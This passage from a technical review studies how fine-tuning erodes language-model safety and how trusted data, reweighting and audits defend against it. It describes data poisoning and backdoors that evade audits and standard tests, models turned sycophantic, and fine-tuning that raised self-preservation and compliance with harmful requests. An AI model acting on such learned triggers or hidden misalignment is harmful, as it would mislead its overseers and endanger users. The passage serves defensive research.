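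That is possible because real models generalise between prompts, which the theorem does not account for. It treats two prompts as overlapping only if they are identical, so "How do I break into a house?" and "Write a guide to breaking into a house" have no overlap. In practice, overlap is a matter of degree. Training on a refusal of one break-in request probably counteracts training on a harmful answer to another, but does much less to counteract training on bad legal advice.

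The same paper analyses keeping the fine-tuned parameters within a fixed distance of the aligned ones, a defence that needs no trusted data. The safety gap then grows by at most that distance times the steepness of the safety loss nearby. In the experiments, this defence could keep the gap small, but the model learned less of the new task than it did with proxy data.

### Safety data that resemble the later task

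Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, found that safety training is more fragile when its data resemble the later task, which seems to contradict the advice to seek resemblance. They took Llama-2-7B without safety training and taught it to follow instructions. Their safety data were 7,774 harmful prompts from BeaverTails with new answers by Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each later task, they ranked these examples by the similarity of their internal representations to those of the task data, and trained separate models on the most and least similar ones. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses after the later fine-tuning. SAMSum is a set of chat conversations with summaries.

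| Later fine-tuning data | No safety data | 1,000 most similar | 1,000 least similar | 5,000 most similar | 5,000 least similar | All 7,774 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmless lists | 79.0 | 78.3 | 76.7 | 74.3 | 71.7 | 69.7 |
| 100 harmful examples | 75.3 | 76.7 | 76.3 | 67.0 | 69.7 | 64.0 |
| Alpaca | 55.3 | 48.3 | 45.3 | 44.7 | 39.7 | 32.3 |
| SAMSum | 55.7 | 55.0 | 47.7 | 39.0 | 35.7 | 29.7 |

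The least similar data did better in seven of the eight comparisons. Most of the differences are only a few points, and any one could be due to chance, but the direction was the same in all eight comparisons on the 13-billion-parameter model. The 5,000-example sets also understate the effect, because two sets of that size drawn from a pool of 7,774 must share at least 2,226 examples.

The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity to the next task. The full collection protected this model better than any subset did, even though it contains all of the most similar examples, so a developer should not discard good safety data merely because it resembles the next task.

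Hsiung and colleagues suggest that similar data use the same internal pathways, so later training overwrites the parameters that refusals depend on. Low similarity may only delay this. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* argues that updates which do not affect safety at first can shift towards the parameters that matter for it as training continues.

Coverage could also be part of the explanation, since the most similar examples are closely clustered and may include fewer kinds of harm. Before any later fine-tuning, the 13-billion-parameter model had a harmful response rate of 16.7% when its safety training used the 5,000 most similar examples, compared with 10.3% for the least similar. Two Gemma models showed the same pattern, but Llama-2-7B did not. Some of the apparent fragility may therefore reflect safety training that was weaker from the start.

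Even if similarity does cause fragility, the finding need not contradict Chen and colleagues, because the two studies compare different datasets. In Chen and colleagues' theorem, proxy data should resemble the original safety data, and the model trains on that proxy throughout fine-tuning. Hsiung and colleagues compare the original safety data with the customer's data, and by default the model no longer trains on the safety data once fine-tuning begins. New training can then weaken what the model learned earlier from prompts like the customer's, because no safety examples reinforce it. Trusted examples mixed into the fine-tuning data counteract harmful updates during training, which is probably why Eiras and colleagues got such good results from examples that resembled the fine-tuning data.

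A provider with several aligned models could therefore start from one whose safety data are unlike the customer's file, then mix in trusted examples that resemble the file. Hsiung and colleagues tested something close to this by adding 3% ordinary safety examples to Alpaca. The harmful response rate was 17.3% for the model aligned on the 5,000 safety examples least similar to Alpaca and 27.7% for the one aligned on the most similar. The drawback in theory is that trusted examples that resemble the customer's file will probably not resemble the original safety data, which loosens the bound on the safety gap.

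### How many random examples reach a rare harm

Once a developer has decided what the trusted set should represent, simple probability gives a minimum size. If a harm type has share p of some pool of examples, n random draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a type with a share of 1%, that is 299 examples. To include every one of k such types, the chance of missing at least one is at most k(1 − p)^n, so n grows only with the logarithm of k. Eleven types, the number of prohibited categories in Qi and colleagues' test, require 537 examples:

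| Share of each type | To include one given type | To include all of 11 types |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 106 |
| 1% | 299 | 537 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,391 |

The same rule can be used in reverse to put an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate of a model that passes all n tests. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, for drug side effects, that the rule also applies to subgroups. If a model answers 300 random prompts safely and 30 of them are medical, its harmful response rate is below about 1% overall but could be nearly 10% on medical prompts.

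The required sample size also depends on the pool the developer draws from. The figure of 299 assumes that every request in the pool is harmful. If only 1% of the requests in a chat log are harmful, and 1% of those are of the type in question, the type makes up one request in 10,000. The developer would need about 30,000 random requests for the same chance of finding one.

One example per type is also a very low standard. To have a 95% chance of getting at least 20 examples of a type that makes up 1% of the data, a developer needs about 2,800 random draws. For the same chance of getting at least 20 of each of eleven such types, the developer needs about 3,400. Collecting 20 of each deliberately takes only 220 examples, but this works only for types that somebody has thought of. The bank in the earlier example would write 20 examples about overstated income only if it already suspected its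 own advisers.

A modest random sample can at least show roughly how much the list leaves out. A standard estimate, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, divides the number of types that occur exactly once in the sample by the sample size. If a reviewer sorts 300 random harmful requests into types and six types occur once, about 2% of harmful requests probably belong to types that the sample missed. The developer can then collect more examples of the types that did appear.

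Including every type of harm takes this many examples, but protection may take fewer. In *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), a defence that uses alignment examples to correct each update lowered the harmful score to 3.5 with only 20 examples. Twenty random draws from eleven equally common types would miss one or two types on average. These gaps may do little damage if the model generalises well from one kind of refusal to another, but the only way to check is to test it on a kind of harm left out of the trusted set.

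### Auditing the customer's file

A developer can also use random sampling to check whether a file is contaminated. Suppose 250 of its 100,000 rows are bad, a contamination rate of 0.25%. By the 3/p rule, a reviewer needs to sample 1,200 rows for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad row. An exact calculation gives about 1,190, because the reviewer never draws the same row twice.

With fewer bad rows, the work grows quickly:

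| Bad rows in 100,000 | Rows to inspect for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 250 | about 1,200 |
| 90 | about 3,300 |
| 50 | about 5,800 |
| 10 | about 25,900 |

If an audit of 1,200 rows finds no bad ones, the file probably has fewer than 250, but it could still contain the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues' German backdoor needed. The required audit also grows with the file. If the same 250 bad rows were in a file of a million, a reviewer would have to inspect about 12,000 rows to find one.

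These calculations assume that the reviewer recognises every bad row. When veterinarians test part of a herd for a disease, their tests can likewise miss sick animals and flag healthy ones, and *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes a method that allows for both errors. If a reviewer notices only half of the bad rows, the audit in the example must roughly double, to 2,400 rows. If the reviewer also flags 1% of the good rows by mistake, inspecting 1,200 rows will produce about twelve false alarms and correctly identify at most about three bad rows.

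Nobody can prove that a file is clean this way. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* points out that absolute proof that animals are free from infection would require testing every animal with a perfect test. Reading all 100,000 rows would cover every example, but reading is not a perfect test. A reviewer would catch openly harmful answers, but not errors outside their expertise or harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals.

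## What happens when the trusted set misses a kind of harm

A trusted set that leaves out one kind of harm can protect a model against it only if training on other kinds of harm changes how the model treats the missing kind. A small example with invented numbers shows how much this matters.

### A worked example

Suppose that training can move a model along just four axes. The first three measure how firmly it refuses to help with fraud, to help with weapons and to give advice on self-harm. The fourth measures its skill at the customer's task. The trusted set contains refusals about fraud and weapons and some good task answers, and on average it moves the model in the direction

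(1, 1, 0, 0.5)

Gradient reweighting takes the dot product of this direction with that of each untrusted example and drops the examples with a negative result. Suppose one example explains how to cheat an insurer, in a format that also suits the customer's task. It moves the model by (−1, 0, 0, 0.2) and scores

(1)(−1) + (1)(0) + (0)(0) + (0.5)(0.2) = −0.9

so the rule drops it. A second example encourages self-harm in the same format. It moves the model by (0, 0, −1, 0.2) and scores

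(1)(0) + (1)(0) + (0)(−1) + (0.5)(0.2) = +0.1

so the rule keeps it. A harmless task example with the direction (0, 0, 0, 0.2) also scores 0.1, and the rule gives the two the same weight.

Adding ten thousand more refusals about fraud and weapons to the trusted set would not help, because the third coordinate would stay at zero. Adding a few refusals about self-harm might not be enough either. If they raise the third coordinate to g, the self-harm example scores 0.1 − g, so the rule drops it only when g is above 0.1. With one self-harm refusal for every twenty about fraud, g would be about 0.05 and the rule would keep the example.

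Now suppose all harms share one refusal direction, so the model has only two axes, refusal and task skill. The trusted refusals about fraud and weapons push the same way, which gives (2, 0.5), and both bad examples become (−1, 0.2). Each scores −2 + 0.1 = −1.9. The rule therefore drops the self-harm example, even though the trusted set contains nothing about self-harm.

Real models probably lie between these extremes. Let c be the cosine similarity between the refusal directions of any two harms, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The self-harm example then scores 0.1 − 2c, because it overlaps with both trusted harms, and the fraud example scores −0.9 − c.

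| Overlap c | Fraud example | Self-harm example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.90 | +0.10 |
| 0.05 | −0.95 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −1.10 | −0.30 |
| 1 | −1.90 | −1.90 |

Here, the rule drops the self-harm example if the overlap c exceeds 0.05. This threshold rises with the example's value for the task. If the example taught the task five times as well, with a fourth coordinate of 1, the rule would drop it only if c exceeded 0.25.

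### Do harms share a direction?

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for parameters that several kinds of harm have in common. They took harmful answers of one kind, such as malware, from a jailbroken model. For each parameter W they computed W × ∂L/∂W, where L is the loss on those answers, which estimates how the loss would change if W were set to zero. They then zeroed about five to ten parameters in every million, choosing those that contributed most to the harmful answers and little to ordinary tasks.

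The researchers tested whether removing the malware parameters also affected other kinds of harm, after filtering out any request in the malware data that touched on those harms. It did make the model much worse at writing hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The effect remained when the researchers stopped the model from refusing, so it was not just extra refusal.

Removing the same parameters did not reduce emergent misalignment, but removing a separate small group did. When Orgad and colleagues identified this group using one kind of bad advice (medical, financial or about extreme sports), removing it often also reduced the misalignment caused by the other kinds. Openly harmful answers therefore seem to depend on one shared set of parameters, and bad advice on another. A trusted set of malware refusals may help against hate speech, but there is less reason to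 expect it to help against bad medical advice.

These experiments show which parameters a behaviour needs, but they don't directly show how training on one harm affects another. Fine-tuning the altered models on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers. *Safety at One Shot* found a high overlap between refusal gradients, which is more direct evidence of a shared direction.

The sharing is not complete. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, built 100 pairs of similar prompts for each of 11 harm categories. One pair asks how to claim someone's tax refund with a stolen ID and how to claim one's own. The average difference in a model's internal activity between the harmful and harmless prompts gives a direction v_c for category c. Pairs from all categories together give a general harm direction v_g, and with v̂_g as its version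 of length 1, the remainder

v_c − (v_c · v̂_g) v̂_g

is the part of the category's direction that the general one does not contain.

If the general direction captured everything about harm, this remainder would represent only the topic. The researchers added it to the model's activity on harmless instructions and asked the model whether the instructions could cause harm. The remainders for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence often changed the answer from "no" to "yes". Those for four other categories, including child abuse and privacy violation, had smaller effects, and those for fraud, malware and economic harm had little or none. The categories ranked in nearly the same order in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

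This suggests that leaving hate speech out of a trusted set would do more damage than leaving out fraud. That is only a guess, since Park and colleagues did not train models on incomplete sets, and recognising harm is different from refusing it. In Qwen, the hate remainder raised judgments of harm by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals only 1% of the time. Adding a remainder also usually strengthened the general harm direction in later layers, so parts that look separate in one layer can merge later in the model.

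### When protection stays local

The talk abstract *Containing Spillover with Minimal Supervision* (Clarke, 2025) defines spillover as the effect that training in one context has on a model's predictions in others. It argues that preventing bad spillover should not require comprehensive alignment data, because such data may be impossible to obtain.

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, compared seven methods under that restriction. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation to try to stop the damage from spreading beyond medicine. When they only mixed the examples into the training data, the model overfitted to them and still gave misaligned answers to general questions. Giving the examples more weight could prevent this, but the model then learned the medical task less well.

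A penalty on the same examples gave a better balance. The model minimised

L_task + β · KL(p_new ‖ p_old)

where L_task is the loss on the medical data, p_new and p_old are the predictions of the fine-tuned and original models on the trusted examples, and β sets the strength. Mixing rewards the model for producing one recorded answer. The penalty compares the probabilities of every possible next token, so each example carries much more information about how the original model behaves. Azarbal and colleagues also point out that the recorded answers came from elsewhere, so a model could learn their particular patterns without staying aligned more broadly.

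Kaczér and colleagues got much better results from mixing. About 270 ordinary examples removed most of the general misalignment caused by bad legal advice. Scoring explains part of the difference. On a judge's scale from 0 to 100, Azarbal and colleagues counted any answer below 80 as misaligned, while Kaczér and colleagues counted only coherent answers below 30. The data probably matter too. Azarbal and colleagues acknowledge that some answers in their conversation set were not especially well aligned, and a more varied safety dataset worked better. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against using a small, flawed trusted set than against mixing in general.

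The penalty's effect on learning depends on which data the developer applies it to. Kaczér and colleagues computed theirs on the customer's own data, and it stopped the model from learning an unusual form of arithmetic. A penalty computed only on trusted prompts leaves the model free to change its responses to the customer's prompts, but it also does nothing directly to prevent harms that the trusted prompts don't cover.

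Azarbal and colleagues' second experiment shows the effect of a missing subject more clearly. They trained a small Gemma model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which is the largest number that divides both exactly. Some prompts asked for the answer. In others, the user proposed an answer, always a correct one, and asked the model to confirm it. The model got better at mathematics but became sycophantic. It agreed with users' wrong answers even to questions it answered correctly when asked directly. It did the same with questions about other mathematics, capital cities and medical advice.

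The researchers then added examples in which the assistant corrects a user about a capital city. These did not prevent sycophancy about greatest common divisors; only corrections on that subject did. Results varied considerably between runs, so this finding is very uncertain, but the researchers also saw elsewhere that trusted data helped mainly on subjects close to those it covered.

### One trigger against five

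A toy experiment by Azarbal and colleagues suggests when protection starts to spread. They taught a Gemma model a rule that assigns a colour to a point in a square based on the point's position and a trigger phrase from one of seven categories, each with 15 phrases. Once the model knew the rule perfectly, they trained it to swap orange and blue, but only for phrases in the category of positive emotions. It should have kept the old rule for the other categories, but its accuracy fell to zero in all of them.

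When the training was repeated with one phrase from another category added, along with its correct colours, the model learned the right colours for that phrase but improved very little elsewhere. With five phrases from that category, each with 20 points, accuracy rose on the rest of the category and also on categories that had contributed no phrases.

This is probably because one phrase is easy to memorise as an exception, while five make it easier to learn that the swap applies only to positive emotions. If refusals work similarly, 100 copies of one refusal about weapons would protect less than a few different refusals, and a trusted set would need several distinct examples of a harm before it helped with others. However, colours are very different from refusals, and there is no particular reason to expect five to be the right number outside this experiment.

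### What weights cannot supply

Selection and reweighting face a further limit, because they can only use what the file contains. Let p(z) be the share of the fine-tuning file that consists of examples like z, and q(z) their share in the data the developer would ideally have. Importance weighting gives each example the weight q(z)/p(z), since

Σ q(z) ℓ(z) = Σ p(z) · [q(z)/p(z)] · ℓ(z)

where ℓ(z) is the loss. The two sides are equal only if p(z) is above zero wherever q(z) is. If 2% of the ideal data are safe replies to people who mention self-harm and the file has none, the weighted loss simply omits that 2%. A model could then have the lowest possible weighted loss and still answer all of those people badly.

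Rare examples are a problem as well. Suppose the file has 10,000 examples, one of which is a safe reply about self-harm. Its weight is 0.02/0.0001, or 200, and each of the others has a weight of about 0.98. A standard measure of how much data a weighted set is worth is

(Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

which comes to about 2,000 here. The single heavy example has made the file as noisy as one a fifth of its size, and everything the model learns from the file about self-harm still depends on one reply.

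No weighting could have worked in the sycophancy experiment, because the file had no incorrect answers to remove and no corrections of mistaken users to emphasise. The developer has to add examples of such corrections.

The gap may matter less if the model is already aligned before fine-tuning. If the training set contains nothing about self-harm and the filter removes the other harmful examples, the model may keep the refusals it already had. But when the only self-harm examples are harmful, giving them a weight of zero stops the model from learning those responses without teaching it safer ones.

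### When protection spreads

Some experiments have left out a whole field and still found a benefit. Kaczér and colleagues selected examples to protect against insecure code, using misaligned models trained only on bad medical, legal and security advice. The selected examples worked, but random ones did nearly as well, so this is weak evidence that knowledge about those three fields carried over to code.

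There is better evidence that good behaviour can spread across fields. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI added a small amount of data on traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare to a model's reinforcement learning. The model scored higher on 44 of 53 evaluations than one trained with equal computing power. In a second run, they removed all health and science conversations from the trait data, and the model still improved on health evaluations graded against doctors' criteria. When they used only health conversations, the model improved on tests of deception and other misbehaviour unrelated to health.

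These conversations taught broad traits, which should carry over more easily than a refusal to discuss one crime. Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on inaccurate medical advice, one that had been through this training and one that had received no reinforcement learning. The trained model's health answers got worse only somewhat more slowly than the other model's, but its behaviour elsewhere held up far better. Part of that advantage may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from these conversations. Similarly, Kaczér and colleagues found that general examples protected general behaviour but left the bad legal advice in place.

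*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) is the most comprehensive study of spillover so far. It covers 24 traits, including cooperation, power-seeking, sycophancy and willingness to help with harmful requests. The researchers strengthened one trait at a time in three models and measured how the other 23 changed. Their four methods were instructions in the prompt, examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 sample answers, and reinforcement learning. For each trait, a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100, and the researchers converted the changes into units of roughly one standard deviation.

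The typical change in an untargeted trait, whether for better or worse, was about a quarter as large as the change in the targeted one. Because this figure includes changes for the worse, it does not mean that a trusted set gives a quarter of its protection to harms it omits. For example, fine-tuning on cooperative answers raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 units on average, and fine-tuning a model to claim that it is sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10. Both effects appeared in all three models.

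Much of the spillover had little to do with the trait the researchers were training. They also fine-tuned the models on data designed to teach no particular trait, and in Qwen3.5-9B this moved traits about half as far as typical spillover did. On average, fine-tuning this model for other traits made it refuse fewer harmful requests and show less care for the user. These shifts closely followed the difference between the model and its base version, which has had no training as an assistant. If the trusted set omits a kind of harm, the model can therefore get worse on it by sliding back towards the base model, as well as by learning from any bad examples in the fine-tuning data.

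Predicting which traits will change is hard. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 had a rank correlation of about 0.35 with the observed spillover from fine-tuning, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Results from the same fine-tuning on the other models were a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.71. A developer could therefore look for gaps in a trusted set by trying it on a cheaper model first. Hunter and colleagues used one run for each combination and models of 9 and 120 billion parameters, so how well this works for the largest models is uncertain.

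A model's earlier training also affects how it generalizes from fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing different specifications of how a model should behave. Two models could then adopt different values after identical alignment fine-tuning. So even if one model learns from a trusted set to avoid a harm the set omits, another model may not.

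### Harm hidden inside good answers

A harmful passage can also sit inside an otherwise useful training example. In the worked example, such data has a high fourth coordinate, which can outweigh the harm in the score. Filters that judge whole examples work poorly on such data. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that two moderation models blocked far fewer harmful exchanges when ordinary task material surrounded them. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead removes individual tokens that a model trained on harmful answers predicts much better than a model trained on good task data does.

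An and colleagues also work with single tokens, but they give each one a weight. Their defence uses the original aligned model and a copy that they deliberately misaligned with 2,500 unsafe examples. If a is the probability that the aligned model gives to a token and m the probability from the misaligned copy, then with the settings they used the token's weight in training is approximately

min(1, 2a/(a + m))

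If both models give a token the same probability, its weight is 1 and the fine-tuned model learns it normally. If the aligned model gives it a probability of 0.01 and the misaligned copy gives it 0.19, its weight is 0.1. Weighting each token this way can keep the useful part of an example while removing most of the harmful part's effect.

The table shows harmful response rates after fine-tuning on data with hidden harm.

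| Model | Surrounding material | No defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | School mathematics | 42.2% | 1.3% |
| | Chat summaries | 77.2% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | School mathematics | 81.2% | 33.3% |
| | Chat summaries | 83.3% | 40.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | School mathematics | 91.5% | 42.0% |
| | Chat summaries | 90.0% | 75.4% |

The defence helped in every case and lowered performance on the customer's task by at most 2.6 points, but most developers would consider only one of the six resulting models safe.

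Missing harm categories probably don't explain the failures. When the same harmful examples appeared on their own in the training data, the defence kept the rate between 1.8% and 3.9% for all three models, so the misaligned copies must have learned enough about those harms. But they had learned from separate harmful exchanges, and may have been worse at recognising the same content in a different setting. If so, a reference set can cover the right subjects but miss the form the harm takes.

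Refusals can have the same gap. In another test, An and colleagues added refusals of standalone harmful requests to the fine-tuning data. Without the defence, Llama answered 1.8% of such requests harmfully, but it did so 85.5% of the time when the request came in the same setting as the hidden harm. The defence lowered the second rate to 26.3%. A developer who mixes ordinary refusals into a contaminated file could produce this pattern by accident, and an ordinary refusal test would not reveal it. Dubiński and colleagues saw a related effect with ordinary conversation and insecure code, and reproduced it in DeepSeek-V3.1 with insecure code and with bad security advice.

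An and colleagues also reduced the number of unsafe examples used to train the misaligned copy. In a test with standalone harmful data, the harmful response rate was 14.3% with 2,500 examples, 15.1% with 500 and 19.8% with 250, so the number of examples mattered fairly little over this range. They warn that the defence may fail against kinds of harm that the examples do not cover. Under the formula, if the misaligned copy never learned a harm, a and m are about equal and the harmful tokens keep their full weight. An and colleagues did not test this by leaving out a category of harm.

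### Finding the thin categories

A developer can look for gaps before training. *Data Advisor* (2024) introduced a way to do this while a language model generates a safety dataset. A second model keeps a running summary of the safety issues the data already cover. At each step, it identifies an issue that is missing or underrepresented, such as cyberbullying, and the generator writes new prompts about it. A safety-trained model answers the prompts.

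The researchers compared this with Self-Instruct, an earlier method that generates new prompts from previous ones without looking at the dataset as a whole. Each method produced 10,000 prompts, which the researchers used to train three models that had no safety training. On CatQA, a test with 50 harmful questions in each of 11 categories, the share of safe answers rose by an average of 51.6 percentage points with the guided data and 41.5 with the Self-Instruct data. The gap was largest for economic harm, at 24 points.

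With the number of examples fixed, the difference must come from what the examples contain. The guided and unguided prompts differed in repetition as well as in coverage of harms. Fewer than 42% of the eight-word sequences in the unguided prompts were distinct, compared with 91.8% in the guided ones. Some of the gain may therefore come from less repetition within each category.

The summary depends on which harms the advising model can name. A category such as "economic harm" may look well covered even if every example is about investment scams and none is about overstating income on a loan application. Pham and colleagues balanced their refusals across a fixed list of categories, and they suggest that future methods could use clustering to find subcategories within each.

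The most direct check is to leave one category out of the trusted set, train as usual and test the model on that category. If the model does about as well as one trained with the full set, the trusted data from the other categories protects it. This test needs more prompts than most benchmarks provide. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the harmful response rate from 5% to 15% at the 5% significance level, a developer needs about 140 prompts in that category for each model. HEx-PHI has 30. Checking 11 categories this way would take about 1,540 prompts and 12 training runs, and it still could not test a category that nobody had listed.

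## When trusted data make the model worse

A trusted set can cover every relevant harm and still make a model less safe. If some of its answers are wrong, the developer is adding harmful examples to the training set. Even correct examples can do damage, because the model can learn when to behave badly from the differences between good and bad data.

### Wrong answers in a public safety dataset

Public safety datasets are the easiest trusted data to obtain. Fang and colleagues tested two of them while fine-tuning four aligned models on five harmless tasks, including school mathematics and medical exam questions. Safety examples made up 10% of each training file, or about 700 to 1,000 examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over four collections of harmful requests. The results after fine-tuning are also averaged over the five tasks.

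| Model | Before fine-tuning | No safety data | BeaverTails | Aegis | Self-written, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 31.6 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 12.4 | 16.4 | 42.2 | 11.8 | 10.7 |
| Mistral | 37.3 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 12.8 | 13.7 |

Adding BeaverTails made Llama 3 five times as likely to answer harmfully, even though Fang and colleagues had removed every example that the dataset labels as unsafe. The problem was probably the answers rather than the requests. When Hsiung and colleagues paired BeaverTails requests with new answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat, the resulting data did protect a model.

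A few mislabelled answers would probably not cause this. In the mixing experiments, about three trusted examples for each harmful one brought the harmful response rate below 5%, so a safety set with 5% errors should still reduce harmful responses overall. More likely, many BeaverTails answers comply with a harmful request in a mild or vague way that the labellers accepted, and the model learns to comply with such requests in general.

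Part of the increase may also reflect different standards for what counts as harmful. WildGuard, the moderation model that scored every answer, flagged 31% of the original Mistral model's answers to BeaverTails requests, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 9%. However, random BeaverTails examples also nearly tripled Llama 3's harmful response rate in the separate DataRx experiments, so the choice of judge probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

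The same dataset can help one model and harm another. Aegis reduced Mistral's rate from 45.5% to 12.8% but more than doubled OLMo 2's already very low rate. A model trained on safety examples learns to give similar answers, so examples worse than its own answers make it less safe. A developer can check for this before training by having the model answer the trusted requests and using one judge to score both its answers and those in the dataset. If the model's answers are safer, the dataset is not good enough for that model.

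### How a model can write its own safety data

The last column of the table shows the results of GR-SAP, the method that Fang and colleagues propose for developers who don't have a model's original safety data. The model generates a substitute, and a moderation model checks it:

1. The model receives the start of a conversation in which it has supposedly refused a request, and it completes the sentence that repeats the request. It does this 512 times for each of 38 subjects, such as theft and human trafficking.
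2. The model answers each request it has generated.
3. A filter removes near-duplicates, requests that have little to do with their subject, and those with unusually predictable or unpredictable wording.
4. WildGuard checks the answers. When it flags one, the model sees the request again with a note that it is harmful and an instruction to refuse, and the refusal replaces the flagged answer.
5. The developer fills the safety share of the training file with equal numbers of corrected and unflagged answers, as far as the supply of corrected ones allows.

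The whole process takes about 13 minutes on a single processor for a typical model. For Llama 3, nearly all of the benefit came from the corrected answers, and filtering the requests had little effect. Correction made almost no difference for OLMo 2, which already rarely gave unsafe answers.

Fang and colleagues used WildGuard both to select the answers to correct and to score the final models, so the result depends heavily on it. Any harm it misses can stay in the training data without appearing in the results. WildGuard can also be too strict. They give Llama 3 agreeing to describe a murder scene for a crime novel as an example of an unsafe answer, but replacing that answer with a refusal would make the model less useful to novelists. Accuracy on the five tasks hardly changed for most combinations of model and task, but they did not test the models on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

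Fang and colleagues varied the share of safety data from 0 to 30% and found that harm usually fell as the share rose to 10%, then increased beyond that. After training on school mathematics with 10% safety data, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 0.9% of the requests in WildJailbreak, one of the four collections. With 30% safety data, the rate was 8.1%. With none, it rose above 20% during training.

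Fang and colleagues suggest that too much added data blurs the boundary between safe and unsafe requests. A shortage of corrected answers could also explain the rise. The model generates 19,456 requests, and typically fewer than a tenth of its answers are unsafe, so before filtering there are at most about 1,900 to correct. A 30% share of a 7,168-example file requires about 1,075 corrected answers, three times as many as a 10% share. If fewer than that remain after filtering, uncorrected answers make up the rest, and the set becomes more like the unedited one that gave Llama 3 almost no protection.

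### When errors in a reference set cancel out

Research on label noise seems to contradict the BeaverTails result. *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting under Label Noise?* (Ghosh and Lan, 2021) trained Meta-Weight-Net with a reference set of 1,000 photographs that also had wrong labels. With a different loss function on the reference set, the method worked about as well as with correct labels.

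The weighting network only needs the average gradient of the reference set to point in the right direction. Ghosh and Lan replaced the usual loss, −log p, with the absolute error, which for label j equals

ℓ(j) = 2(1 − p_j)

where p_j is the probability that the classifier gives to that label. The sum of this loss over all K possible labels is always 2(K − 1), so the sum of the gradients is zero. Now suppose that a share η of the labels is replaced by random ones. The expected gradient for an example with true label y is

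(1 − η)∇ℓ(y) + (η/K) Σ_j ∇ℓ(j) = (1 − η)∇ℓ(y)

The errors cancel out, leaving a gradient that points the same way but is shorter, so the model learns more slowly. With 40% noise the gradient is 0.6 times as long, and under the paper's convergence bound, training then needs at least 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many steps as with correct labels.

| Accuracy (%) | Correct reference labels | Noisy reference labels, usual loss | Noisy reference labels, absolute error |
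|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 40% random labels | 70.4 | 63.0 | 70.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% random labels | 63.3 | 55.8 | 63.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 30% flipped to one wrong class | 66.8 | 66.4 | 66.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% flipped to two wrong classes | 87.0 | 87.9 | 85.4 |

The proof covers only labels corrupted at random. If every mislabelled cat is labelled a dog, the errors all push in the same direction, so they don't cancel. The noisy reference set still worked fairly well in that case because the correct label remained the most common one. On CIFAR-10 with 30% of labels flipped to one class, it lowered accuracy from 91.0% to 88.7%. Once half of the labels in a class are flipped, the wrong label is at least as common as the right one, and the method cannot identify the correct one.

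Safety data resemble the flipped labels more than the random ones, because the errors that matter are answers that help when they should refuse, and no opposite errors cancel them. A language model's training loss, −log p, also lacks the cancelling property. Ghosh and Lan used the reference set only to adjust a small weighting network, so the classifier never trained directly on its labels, whereas a model that trains on BeaverTails is trained to imitate every wrong answer in it. A developer can probably tolerate more errors in a set that ranks or weights other data than in one that goes into the training file. This is an inference from results on photographs, and the ranking would still suffer if the errors were all in the same direction.

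Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still misalign a model, so checking each answer is not a complete safeguard.

### How good examples hide bad behaviour

Mixing in ordinary conversation hid the effects of training on insecure code until a prompt resembled the training data. Dubiński and colleagues found the same with recipes. In their dataset, every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and all other recipes were safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix with 20% fish recipes and then asked it questions unrelated to cooking.

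The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it gave some when the researchers put the same questions in a maritime setting. The rate was 4.3% for a question about making quick money in the maritime industry and 8.7% for one from a user bored on a fishing trip. The model did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a general test of truthfulness, so that test did not reveal the misalignment either.

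Misalignment in this model rose with the share of poisonous recipes, so the good recipes did not make it more dangerous on average. However, they made the standard test misleading. The good data also removed surprisingly little misalignment in the insecure-code mixtures. When the prompt asked for a Python string, cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered GPT-4o's misalignment rate only from 25.0% to 22.3%, and GPT-4.1's from 43.3% to 31.2%.

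For some individual questions, adding good examples increased misalignment. When a user offered to grant GPT-4o one wish, the models trained on the largest share of insecure code did not have the highest rate of misaligned answers under the coding prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three mixing levels to check such patterns, and found differences too large to be explained by chance.

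### How good examples can create a backdoor

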